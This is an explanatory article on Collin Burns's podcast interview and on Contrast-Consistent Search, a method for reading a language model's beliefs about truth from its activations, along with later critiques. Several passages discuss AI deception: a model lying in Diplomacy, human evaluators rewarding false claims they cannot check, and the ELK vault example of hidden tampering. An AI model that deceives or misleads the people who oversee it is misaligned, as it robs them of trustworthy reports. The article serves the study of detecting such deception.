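# Collin Burns on The Inside View: discovering latent knowledge in language models

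## The interview and the problem it discusses

In early 2023 Michaël Trazzi, host of the podcast *The Inside View*, interviewed Collin Burns, then a second-year PhD student in machine learning at UC Berkeley, for more than two and a half hours. They discussed a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The problem is how to find out, without relying on what a language model writes, whether it takes a statement to be true. A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict which words come next. Together with Jacob Steinhardt, Dan Klein and Haotian Ye, Burns had recently written a paper on the problem, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for the answer in the model's internal activity.

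Trazzi describes the podcast as a place to discuss "inside views" about existential risk from AI, meaning predictions based on the details of a problem rather than the record of similar cases. About half of the material he published from the Burns episode covers research strategy. In it, Burns criticized both the theory and the experiments then common in alignment, called for more new lines of work, and explained why he avoids human labels. In the other half, which covers the paper, he explained why a model might keep track of truth internally, why honest models would be safer, and why lying would probably leave a trace inside the model. The chapter list also contains two forecasts about AI progress.

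Burns had already helped to build two widely used tests of language models, one covering general knowledge across many subjects (*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*) and one made of competition mathematics problems (the MATH dataset). His personal website lists both, along with his 2015 world record of 5.25 seconds for solving a Rubik's Cube. He worked with Steinhardt and Klein at Berkeley, then joined OpenAI's Superalignment team. In a December 2023 talk, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns (2023) said that OpenAI had formed the team that July because it thought AI systems smarter than people might arrive fairly soon. His next job, at Anthropic, began in December 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department picked Burns to lead its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models.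 He was out after four days, according to the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026); MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had realized he used to work for Anthropic. A department official told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that the department had simply decided to move in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said that it chose another director, Chris Fall, while Burns was still in onboarding.

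### Activations, probes and labels

When a language model processes a text, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations, or hidden states. No one can read them directly, but they hold whatever the model has computed about the text so far, since it uses them to produce the next word.

Researchers examine activations with a probe, a small classifier that they train on those numbers while leaving the model itself unchanged. Suppose someone wants to know whether a model registers the mood of a film review. They run a thousand reviews through the model, save the activations for each, and train the probe to sort the good reviews from the bad. If the probe then sorts new reviews correctly, the activations carry information about mood. The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the list by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into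 a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training finds a good w and b. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it when generating text.

The film-review probe needs someone to label each review as good or bad. An unsupervised method uses no labels marking which answers are correct. For truth, this sounds close to impossible, and Burns has said he thought so too before the results came in. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

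Human feedback means training a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Burns and Izmailov (2024) illustrated it with a few lines of code in their OpenAI talk *Weak to Strong Generalization*. A model writes a short program and says that it multiplies numbers by two. A person reads the program, sees that the description is right, and rewards the answer. If the model had said "by four", the person would have spotted the error and penalized it. But if the program is too complicated for expert programmers to follow and the model says it is secure, the person cannot check the claim, so the reward no longer depends on whether the claim is right.

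### Honesty and truthfulness

Being truthful means saying what is true, while being honest means saying what one believes, whether or not it is true. A physician in 1750 who recommended bloodletting because he believed it worked was honest but wrong. Someone who thinks a horse will lose but tells a friend it will win is being dishonest, even if the horse wins.

Burns aims for honesty rather than truthfulness. Training directly for truthfulness requires an outside standard of what is true, and no person will have one for the questions that matter most. Honesty depends only on the model's own beliefs, which Burns hopes to find in its activations. He does not insist on the distinction, and has written that he ultimately cares about the practical question of whether it would be basically fine to act as though the model's outputs were true. An honest model with poor knowledge would fail that test,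 so the goal assumes a model that knows a great deal.

It also assumes that a model has beliefs to report. Burns does not claim that his paper shows that existing models have beliefs in any very meaningful sense. He expects later models to have them in a stronger sense, though he admits he cannot say exactly what that sense is.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The general problem already had a name when Burns took it up. In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

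The report's main example is a vault with a diamond in it. An AI system runs the vault's many locks and machines, which are too complicated for the owners to operate themselves. Part of the system is a predictor that takes a plan of action and forecasts what the security camera will show. The owners look at the forecast video and approve plans that end with the diamond in its place. But a thief might put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the video would look perfect. To forecast that video accurately, the predictor has to represent the theft and the screen somewhere in its activations, but the owners see only the video.

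The owners could try to solve this by training a second component, a "reporter", to read the predictor's activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can supply correct answers for simple cases, where they know what happened, but two quite different reporters would do equally well on those cases. One translates the predictor's knowledge into plain language. The other answers with what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video is misleading, and the owners' labels are wrong in those cases, so more labels of the same kind don't help.

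The Alignment Research Center approached this problem theoretically. One researcher proposes a training strategy, and another tries to describe a way a neural network could develop that would make the strategy produce the wrong reporter. The counterexample can be unlikely as long as it is conceivable. A strategy that withstood these attempts would be very useful because it would not depend on guesses about how networks turn out in practice.

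Burns wants to solve much the same problem under easier conditions. He told Trazzi that "actual deep learning systems in practice aren't worst case systems". They generalize remarkably well, often for reasons nobody can explain, and he suspects that a solution will have to use such regularities. For now, he also sets aside the case of a model that actively tries to scramble its own activations. His counterpart to the vault example is a future language model he calls GPT-n, which has trained on dated news articles until it can predict next month's news. Its picture of the world would be better than any person's, but nobody would know how to extract its beliefs. A method built on an observed regularity works only as long as that regularity holds, and the theorists' counterexamples are a reasonable list of ways it could fail.

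### What present experiments can say about future models

In early 2023, Burns judged language models to be at human level or below, so people could mostly tell a good answer from a bad one. He chose his method because he expects that people will not be able to do this with a future GPT-n. A company that kept using human feedback could then limit the model to claims people can assess, and lose much of its usefulness, or let it go further and end up rewarding false claims that evaluators mistook for true ones.

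This is why much experimental alignment work left Burns unsatisfied. Suppose a team uses human feedback to make GPT-3 truthful. Their method depends on people who can recognize a true answer, which people will no longer be able to do with a future model, GPT-n. Even complete success with GPT-3 therefore wouldn't show that the method works on GPT-n. Theoretical work does address future systems, but Burns found much of it hard to verify, or dependent on assumptions that aren't obviously true. He wanted to test ideas by experiment, on a problem as close as possible to the future one.

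Burns leaves out human labels to get closer to the case where people don't know the answers. A method that never uses the correct answers runs the same way whether or not people know them. Researchers can test it on questions they can answer, use the answers only to score it afterwards, and take a good score as some evidence of how it would do on questions they can't answer.

Burns points out that a model can be "unsupervised" in a weak sense that does not help. GPT-3 learned from raw text without labelled answers, but it learned to predict what people would write, and people are often wrong. CCS ignores the model's outputs for this reason, but the activations might also reflect people's mistakes. Burns guesses that current models represent little more than "what a human would say is true", while a far more capable model might also represent what it takes to be true itself. If so, a method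 could do well on current models because they contain only the first of these representations.

In a written exchange with Burns, Christiano agreed with much of the argument but objected to the weight it puts on labels. He said unsupervised methods mostly work when truth has a simple representation in the activations. In that case an ordinary probe trained with labels should work too, as long as training favors simple solutions, because reporting the truth would be much simpler than any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report. The question is therefore how simply models represent truth. Christiano thought unsupervised methods were mainly useful as a check. Adding labels can only improve the odds of success, but a method that performs well only with labels has probably fitted itself to them. He was also interested in whether such methods would work on a program that plays Go, which has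 never trained on human statements.

Burns largely accepted the point about checking, but he has a broader hope for unsupervised methods. He wants to collect enough properties that truth has and other features lack that only one feature in the activations fits them all, and he doubts that human oversight would add much. Christiano's objection seems right about CCS as it stood, which used very few such properties. Whether a longer list could single out truth was an open question, and neither of them had data on it.

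At OpenAI, Burns tried another way to study the future problem of supervising superhuman systems using current models. Burns and Izmailov described training a strong model on the flawed labels of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for the human supervisor and the strong one for the superhuman system. This setup brings back supervision, but makes it unreliable, as Burns expects human supervision to be.

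Burns still did not dismiss the approaches that try to make up for the limits of human judgment. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is easier to attack than to defend. In amplification, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants, and the combined answer is then used to train the next model. Burns told Trazzi that these approaches have a reasonable chance of working, but it bothered him that so much of a small field had settled on them. He called alignment "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that researchers had not yet worked out the right approach even in outline, and he wanted more people to start again from first principles.

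The urgency of that problem depends on how soon models surpass the people who judge them. Trazzi's chapter list includes two relevant forecasts: an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2026, and automated AI research within five years. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-level scores in July 2025, earlier than forecast. The Cognitive Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom, and Why China is Refusing H20s*, a podcast episode on the AI news of that summer, treated the medals as in line with the existing trend. The models had surpassed most people at the task, but expert graders could still judge their proofs. The forecast for automated research runs until early 2028. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, said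 full automation could come in 2030 or 2031, two or three years later than forecast.

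## How Contrast-Consistent Search works and how well it did

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) designed CCS to search a model's activations for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does. They expected few other features to behave this way. The method requires a set of questions with two possible answers each and access to the model's activations.

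### From contrast pairs to predictions

The researcher first writes out every question twice, once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts are called a contrast pair. One of them is true, but the procedure does not record which. The answers can also be other words, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

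The model then processes both texts, and the researcher saves its activations at the final token (a word or piece of a word), normally from the last layer. The activations for the two texts differ for two reasons. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. Only the second difference matters, but a probe could easily pick up the first instead. For example, a probe could answer "Yes" to every question by giving every "Yes" text a probability of 1 and every "No" text a probability of 0, and it would still be perfectly consistent and confident.

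To prevent this, Burns and colleagues average the activations of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average from each of them. They do the same separately for the "No" texts. With h for the original activations and μ for the average of each group, the adjusted activations x are:

x(Yes) = h(Yes) − μ(Yes)

x(No) = h(No) − μ(No)

After the subtraction, both groups have an average of zero, so a linear probe can no longer put all the "Yes" texts on one side and all the "No" texts on the other. The researchers found that CCS does not work at all without this step. They also rescale the numbers, which matters less.

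The subtraction is safe only if each answer is right about equally often. If "Yes" were correct for nearly every question, the average "Yes" activation would also contain most of the signal for truth, and subtracting the average would remove that signal too. Burns and colleagues avoided this by balancing their datasets, which they could do because they knew the answers. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) point out that real data may be imbalanced. For example, someone who wants a model to identify malicious code will probably have mostly harmless code to train on.

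The method then applies the linear probe from the film-review example, p = σ(w · x + b), to both texts with the same weights. This gives p(Yes), the probability that the text ending in "Yes" is true, and p(No), the probability that the text ending in "No" is true. Burns told Trazzi that models often represent useful features in a simple, linear way, which is why he thought such a basic probe might be enough.

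Ordinary training would now compare these probabilities with the correct answers. CCS instead adjusts w and b to minimize the sum of two penalties, or losses, averaged over all the contrast pairs:

consistency loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]²

confidence loss = [min(p(Yes), p(No))]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, so a probe could minimize it by giving 0.5 and 0.5 for every question. The confidence loss penalizes that answer by squaring the smaller probability, which pushes at least one of the two toward zero. If the confidence loss were used alone, a probe could minimize it by rating both answers false every time. Both losses are zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

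After training, p(Yes) and 1 − p(No) are two estimates of the same thing, the probability that the answer is "Yes". They may not agree exactly, so the prediction is their average:

prediction = ½ [p(Yes) + (1 − p(No))]

Suppose the probe gives p(Yes) = 0.9 and p(No) = 0.2 for the question about cats. The probabilities add up to 1.1, so the consistency loss is 0.1² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The total loss is 0.05, and the prediction is 0.85, a fairly confident "Yes". The table compares this with other possible outputs.

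| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The evasive answer of 0.5 and 0.5 has five times the loss of the confident one. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger (2023) calculated that a probe giving the same probability every time does best at 0.4, not 0.5, with a loss of 0.2. He also found that trained probes sometimes had a loss above 0.2 on new questions. These probes had overfitted their training data, and they often rated both halves of a new pair true, or both false.

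Their accuracy stayed high anyway, because the prediction depends only on which half gets the higher probability. A probe that gives 0.95 and 0.8 is badly inconsistent, but it still predicts "Yes". Burns replied that he cared much more about accuracy than loss. He also thought the difference between training and test questions mattered less than usual, since a method without labels can train directly on the questions people want answered.

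The logical consistency that inspired the method also seems to account for less of its success than one would expect. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Meta's language model Llama-2-7b, using a slightly modified confidence loss. On Amazon product reviews, the probes reached 93% accuracy with both losses, 94% with the confidence loss alone and 67% with the consistency loss alone. The consistency loss still did poorly alone when the 0.5 answer was blocked by other means. Schouten and Bloem attribute this to the confidence loss steering the probe toward whatever varies most in the activations, which in contrast pairs is often the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The consistency loss did help on film reviews, where adding it raised accuracy from 81% to 87%.

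Training starts from random weights, which can affect the result. Burns and colleagues trained each probe ten times and, without using labels, kept the run with the lowest loss. When Schouten and Bloem tried 30 random starts per dataset, accuracy barely varied on the product reviews. On a harder dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

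### Telling true from false

The first two rows of the table have the same loss, although one predicts "Yes" and the other "No". Swapping the two probabilities never changes either penalty, so a probe that gets every question right has the same loss as one that gets every question wrong. At best, CCS separates true answers from false ones without identifying which group is which.

Burns and colleagues suggest a way to tell which group is the true one without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" in one group and "Two plus two is five" in the other. If the grouping is right, exactly one of these statements is true, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The researcher can run both combined statements through the probe, and the group that gets the "or" statement should be the true one. Burns and colleagues say this works "in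 principle" if the model can also evaluate combined statements, but they did not test it.

Burns and his colleagues scored each probe's answers on the test set both as given and reversed, and reported the higher accuracy. A probe that gets 30% of its answers right therefore counts as 70% accurate. The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan objected to this in a review of the work about a year later. Under this rule CCS cannot score below chance, an advantage the competing methods did not have. The rule also uses the correct answers, which weakens the paper's repeated claim to use no labels. Chan still thought the results would generally hold up under fairer scoring.

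On 400 test questions, taking the better of the two scores would raise the expected accuracy of a probe that guesses at random only from 50% to about 52%. But when Roger used this rule to score untrained probes with random weights, they averaged 75% on some easy datasets. An arbitrary combination of activations evidently has a good chance of correlating with the right answers or with their opposites, and the rule counts either as success. Burns accepted that future work should use random probes as a baseline, though he doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. He also pointed out that going from 75% to 95%, roughly the accuracy of the trained probes, removes four fifths of the errors.

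The missing information is a single yes-or-no choice. A person could supply it by answering a few easy questions, provided the probe points the same way on hard ones. This is a bigger problem for the claim that CCS uses no labels than for the hope of questioning models that know more than people. Still, researchers do not routinely use the conjunction test. When Canavan and colleagues tested CCS in 2026, they also chose whichever direction scored better.

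### Accuracy on ten datasets

Burns and colleagues tested six language models, all small by later standards. T5, UnifiedQA and T0 process a text with one network and generate a reply with another. GPT-J, like GPT-3, is a single network that predicts the next word. RoBERTa and DeBERTa learned by filling in missing words. The researchers used ten datasets, covering the sentiment of reviews, the topics of articles, logical inference, story completion, reading comprehension and everyday physical knowledge. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and turned them into questions with two possible answers, using about nine wordings, or prompts, per dataset. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the rest.

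The researchers compared CCS with three other methods. The first, zero-shot prompting, means asking the model a question directly, without worked examples, and taking the answer it rates more likely. Models often lean toward one answer whatever the question, so the second method, calibrated zero-shot, shifts the cut-off until each answer is chosen half the time. Like CCS, this takes advantage of the balanced data. The third, logistic regression, is a linear probe trained with the correct answers, and the researchers treated it as a ceiling. They left T0 out of the averages because it had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

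| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 60.1% | 68.6% | 53.2% | 55.4% | 76.8% | 62.8% |
| Calibrated zero-shot | 64.3% | 76.3% | 56.0% | 58.8% | 80.4% | 67.2% |
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Supervised logistic regression | 79.8% | 86.1% | 78.0% | 84.6% | 89.8% | 83.7% |

CCS beats calibrated zero-shot prompting by four points of accuracy on average, but most of that comes from T5, where the difference is almost 13 points. Without T5, the average gain is just under two points, and on RoBERTa CCS does worse. Changing the wording of the prompt affects the accuracy of CCS about half as much as it does the accuracy of zero-shot prompting. Two simpler methods that just cluster the contrast pairs came within about a point of CCS.

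Matching zero-shot prompting without labels was enough to surprise Burns, who had not set out to beat it. Christiano was less impressed because he thought the activations would naturally contain a clear feature resembling the answer the model was about to give. Burns agreed, but he would have guessed that finding this feature required labels.

CCS did poorly on GPT-J, the model most like the ones Burns ultimately wants to question. It reached 61.7%, not far above chance. The supervised probe reached 78.0%, so the activations contained information that CCS missed. Burns has written that the method seems less consistent on models of this kind, for reasons he did not understand well.

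Roger traced part of the trouble to the end of the text. Adding a phrase such as "That's right!" after the answer sharply reduced CCS's accuracy on GPT-J's last layer but didn't affect the supervised probe. Accuracy fell less with activations from eight layers earlier. He suspects that GPT-J's last layer mostly keeps information useful for predicting the next word, so a distracting phrase can displace information about whether the earlier statement was true. The extra phrases made no difference on UnifiedQA.

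In the table, CCS closes about 24% of the gap between calibrated zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe (4.0 of 16.5 points). With uncalibrated prompting as the baseline, it closes about 40% (8.4 of 20.9 points). Christiano put the figure at about half, but he may have been reading an earlier version of the paper.

By either calculation, most of the gap remains. Christiano said this would look like a negative result if the supervised probe's outputs were simply the model's honest answers. But labels probably also teach a probe what the task is, such as what counts as a plausible ending to a story. The gap therefore reflects both knowledge that CCS failed to find and information about the task that it never received, and the experiment cannot show how much each contributes.

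### Transfer between tasks

A probe could score well by learning some quirk of one dataset. To check for this, Burns and colleagues trained probes on each dataset and tested them on all the others. In most cases, accuracy stayed close to that of a probe trained on the test task. Probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, slightly better than the 71.2% average for probes trained and tested on the same dataset. The Amazon probes were trained on texts ending in "positive" or "negative" but still worked on texts ending in "Yes" or "No". The researchers suspect that easy tasks work well for training because right and wrong answers differ more clearly in the activations.

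This is good evidence that CCS finds something the tasks have in common. Roger supports it with a related test, in which a single probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each. But Burns and colleagues say their scoring rule chooses the better labeling for "a given test set". If they applied it to each pair of datasets, a probe that pointed toward truth on reviews and toward falsehood on stories would still count as having transferred. A probe for questions that nobody can answer would have to point the same way on every dataset.

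### When the model's output is unreliable

Burns and colleagues tested whether CCS still works when a model's output is false by putting a series of absurd answers before each question. In one, the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, and in another, human life expectancy in the United States was ten years. A model trained to continue text might imitate these answers and get the next question wrong too, even if its activations still distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

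On UnifiedQA, the prefix cut calibrated zero-shot accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%. With activations from the part of the model that processes the question, CCS accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. With activations from the part that generates the reply, it fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, so the false context seems to reduce accuracy in the later stages.

This is hard to interpret because, as the researchers acknowledge, a prefix of correct answers had a similar effect. UnifiedQA may have been confused by the unfamiliar format and not the falsehoods, which is quite different from knowing the answer and giving another. The researchers did find some sign of imitation. After the prefix, which contains several numerical answers, the model assigned more probability to numbers even when the question was about the sentiment of a film review.

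The prefix also had little effect on the other models. Zero-shot accuracy on GPT-J rose three points, and on DeBERTa the prefix lowered CCS accuracy more than zero-shot accuracy. Across the five models, zero-shot accuracy fell only from 67.2% to 65.4%, while CCS stayed at 71.2%.

A less publicized experiment gives clearer evidence that a model's activations can hold information its output does not show, at least for one easy task. Burns and colleagues took a version of DeBERTa that had learned only to fill in blanks, gave it Amazon reviews with no blanks to fill, and placed the proposed answer near the start of the text instead of the end. There was then little reason to expect the answer in the model's output at the final token. Reading the answer from that output gave 71.6% accuracy, while CCS reached 93.7% using activations at the same position.

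### Limits

Burns and colleagues note that CCS works only if the model's activations separate true from false inputs along some direction. This requires a model that can judge whether an input is true and actually does so while processing it. They did not know when both conditions hold. CCS also handles only questions with two answers, one of them clearly right. Its probabilities are not calibrated, so a prediction of 0.85 does not mean that the answer is right 85% of the time.

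They tested no model that was actively lying, because they knew of no existing setup for doing so. One possible test they mention involves Diplomacy, a strategy game in which players gain by deceiving each other. A model trained to play it might learn to lie in ways that are hard to detect from its messages, while its activations still encoded that the messages were false. They thought CCS might be able to detect this, perhaps after changes to ensure that it recovers whether a statement is true and not just what the model would say about it.

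## What the search finds when other features compete with truth

CCS can be trusted to find truth only if few other features take opposite values for a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues expected this to be the case, but Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions can meet the same requirement. They then built prompts in which CCS found a feature other than truth.

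### Two theorems

Let h be any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question. It need not have anything to do with the answer. Suppose h is 1 when the question has an even number of letters and 0 when it has an odd number. Now take a probe with these outputs:

p(Yes) = h

p(No) = 1 − h

Substituting them into the two CCS losses gives:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

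The second loss is zero because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always zero. The probe's prediction is:

prediction = ½ [h + (1 − (1 − h))] = h

The first theorem shows that a probe can have the lowest possible CCS loss while answering every question by counting letters. "Are cats mammals?" has 14 letters, so the probe answers "Yes", and "Is ice cold?" has nine, so it answers "No". A probe that answers every question correctly would have the same loss.

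The second theorem extends the result to imperfect probes. For any probe and any list of desired answers, there is another probe with the same loss that gives those answers. Farquhar and colleagues construct it by keeping the original probabilities wherever they already give the desired answer and replacing each p with 1 − p everywhere else. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the prediction drops from 0.85 to 0.15. The consistency loss stays the same because each pair's sum differs from 1 by 0.1. The original confidence loss would change because it depends only on how close the lower probability is to 0. The researchers therefore use a symmetrical version, which squares the smallest distance between either probability and 0 or 1. That distance is 0.1 for both pairs.

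Adding more rules of logic would not obviously help. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, the philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) consider the property "true and commonly believed". The probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to one, as they do for any property. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that testing a probe against all the axioms of probability would rule out some properties but would fall far short of isolating truth.

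The theorems prove only that such probes exist. A linear probe can count letters only if the activations contain the count in a suitable form, and even then training might settle on a different feature. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge both points. The theorems do show that a low loss is not by itself evidence that a probe has found truth. Which feature a probe finds depends on which ones are prominent in the activations, and experiments are needed to determine that.

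### Random words and other people's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested three models: T5, which Burns and colleagues had used; a version of T5 trained to follow instructions; and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model that predicts the next word. They trained CCS probes from 50 random starts in each setting. For comparison, they used two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering.

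In the first experiment, half the film reviews, chosen at random, had the word "Banana" added to the end, and the other half had "Shed". Without these words, all three methods classified the sentiment of the reviews well on Chinchilla. With them, accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The two standard methods sorted the reviews by their last word instead, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

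Both halves of a contrast pair end in the same added word, but the gap between the "positive" and "negative" halves is evidently different when that word is "Banana" than when it is "Shed". The word's effect therefore doesn't cancel out. CCS subtracts the average of each group, which removes what all the "positive" texts share but leaves this variation in place.

Bananas don't appear in real datasets, so the next experiment used a person's opinion as the competing feature. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. All three methods then predicted Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting the review's actual sentiment. The instruction-trained T5 was more resistant, and the effect was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

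The Alice prompt is loaded because it contains the claim that everyone copies her, followed by the question "What do you think?" This makes Alice's answer a reasonable prediction for the next word. It is also unclear whether the probes represent her beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may only detect whether the final word matches the one Alice used. Either way, the probes missed something that could be found, since a supervised probe worked well in all of the experiments.

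A subtler version leaves out Alice's opinion on the question being asked. The task is to choose the topic of a short text. In the prompt's worked examples, Alice answers correctly except when the text is about a company. She gets those wrong because she dislikes capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes trained on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer, but they did fairly well on other topics. They differed from the other probes only in their random starting weights. The standard methods mostly gave the right answer, and the instruction-trained T5 was accurate throughout.

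The wording of an ordinary prompt can also affect what the search finds. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Chinchilla probes did better when the prompt included instructions to interpret each question literally and avoid popular myths. This pattern was not clear in the other two models. Farquhar and colleagues call these details irrelevant, which seems too strong for a model that imitates whoever appears to be speaking. But the instructions should not change the knowledge stored in the model, and someone without the right answers would have no principled way to choose between the prompts.

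### How much the consistency loss contributes

In the last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the predictions of CCS with those of principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which data vary most. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This is weak evidence on its own, since two methods that both partly track the truth tend to fail on the same hard questions. But a comparison in the original paper supports the same conclusion.

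Burns and colleagues compared CCS with two simpler methods that use contrast pairs but not the CCS loss. Both first subtract the activations for the "No" text from those for the "Yes" text. One then takes the top principal component of these differences. The other, a bimodal search, looks for a direction along which the differences form two separate clusters.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | Average |
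|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | 62.1% | 78.5% | 61.7% | 71.5% | 82.1% | 71.2% |
| Top principal component | 65.7% | 77.0% | 60.8% | 68.3% | 78.8% | 70.1% |
| Bimodal search | 63.6% | 77.9% | 61.9% | 67.4% | 80.0% | 70.2% |

The AI researcher Scott Emmons drew attention to this comparison in May 2023. Using slightly lower figures from another version of the paper, he calculated that the simpler methods reach 97% and 98% of CCS's accuracy. By the table's figures, both achieve about 95% of CCS's improvement over the 50% that guessing would give. Emmons concluded that the contrast pairs drive almost all of the performance. The two texts in a pair differ only in their final answer, so once the averages are subtracted, the largest remaining difference is often whether the answer is right, and almost any method that looks for a large difference will find it.

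Principal component analysis also rewards confidence and consistency in its own way. Let u be the score of the "Yes" text along some direction and v the score of the "No" text. The method looks for the direction with the largest variance of u − v, which is:

Var(u − v) = Var(u) + Var(v) − 2 Cov(u, v)

The first two terms are large when scores spread far from the middle, much as the confidence loss requires. The last term adds to the total when u and v move in opposite directions, as the consistency loss requires. Emmons credits this breakdown to the researcher Nora Belrose.

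But the simpler method can fail badly when the activations come from a different position in the text. Schouten and Bloem took them from the period token after the answer. On three of their nine datasets, the top principal component scored between 51% and 56%, while CCS scored between 92% and 98%. The second or fourth component still contained the information. So Emmons's reading holds for the original experiments, which took activations at the answer, but the choice of objective matters more when they are taken elsewhere.

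### One truth-like feature or many

Another way to test the premise is to count the different probes that would pass. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Roger trained a CCS probe, then a second one at right angles to the first, so that it could not use the same direction in the activations. He repeated this 20 times. On UnifiedQA, accuracy with all the datasets combined went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second, and declined only slightly over the rest. He concluded that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that singling out the one that corresponds to a model's beliefs could be hard. The good scores of his untrained probes also suggest that many directions are related to the right answers.

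Burns replied that he had never claimed to find a unique direction. He wanted to know whether the 20 probes give different answers. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters, many different planes can pass between them, and all sort the statements the same way. Roger offered an extreme case in which every true statement has the activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one has (−1, −1, …, −1). Any single number in the list is then enough to tell true statements from false ones.

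Roger also found that removing one direction, the line between the average true statement and the average false one, reduced every probe's accuracy to about 50%. Burns took this as a sign that there is just one truth-like feature. The commenters who discussed the result with Roger thought it might have more to do with geometry than with language models, since the same thing happens with simple made-up data.

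Roger's experiment cannot settle this because no two candidate features give different answers to his questions. But in the DeepMind experiments, when Alice misjudges companies, CCS probes trained on the same data split into two groups that give opposite answers. At least in that setting, two features behave like truth under negation but differ in practice.

### Negated sentences and next-word models

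Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on pairs closer to the idea behind it, such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". They used activations from LLaMA 30b, a next-word model from Meta. The probes achieved very low losses, between 0.003 and 0.013, but were 50% to 57% accurate. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to detect negation. In one of these layers, they gave sentences without "not" an average probability of 0.99 and sentences with it 0.01.

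Subtracting the group averages should have prevented this, and for a linear probe it largely would. The probes behind these figures had an extra layer of 100 units, so they could pick up differences that remain after the subtraction. Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes across the other setups they tried, so the extra layer may not fully explain the result. Their test shows that a probe can reach a nearly perfect loss while giving almost useless answers, as the theorems allow.

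They also found that labels do not solve the problem. Probes trained with correct answers on six sets of sentences, almost all without negation, scored 81% to 83% on a new set of scientific facts. On negated versions of those facts, they scored 37% to 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and some negated sentences about companies to the training data raised their scores on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

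Later work on Llama-2-7b suggests a reason. Schouten and Bloem took statements placing a city in a country, and varied both the country and whether the statement contained a negation. They found three separate directions in the activations, which track whether the whole statement is true, whether it would be true without the negation, and whether it contains a negation. The first two always agree in sentences without "not", so a probe trained on such sentences could rely on either. If it relies on the second, it will label true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

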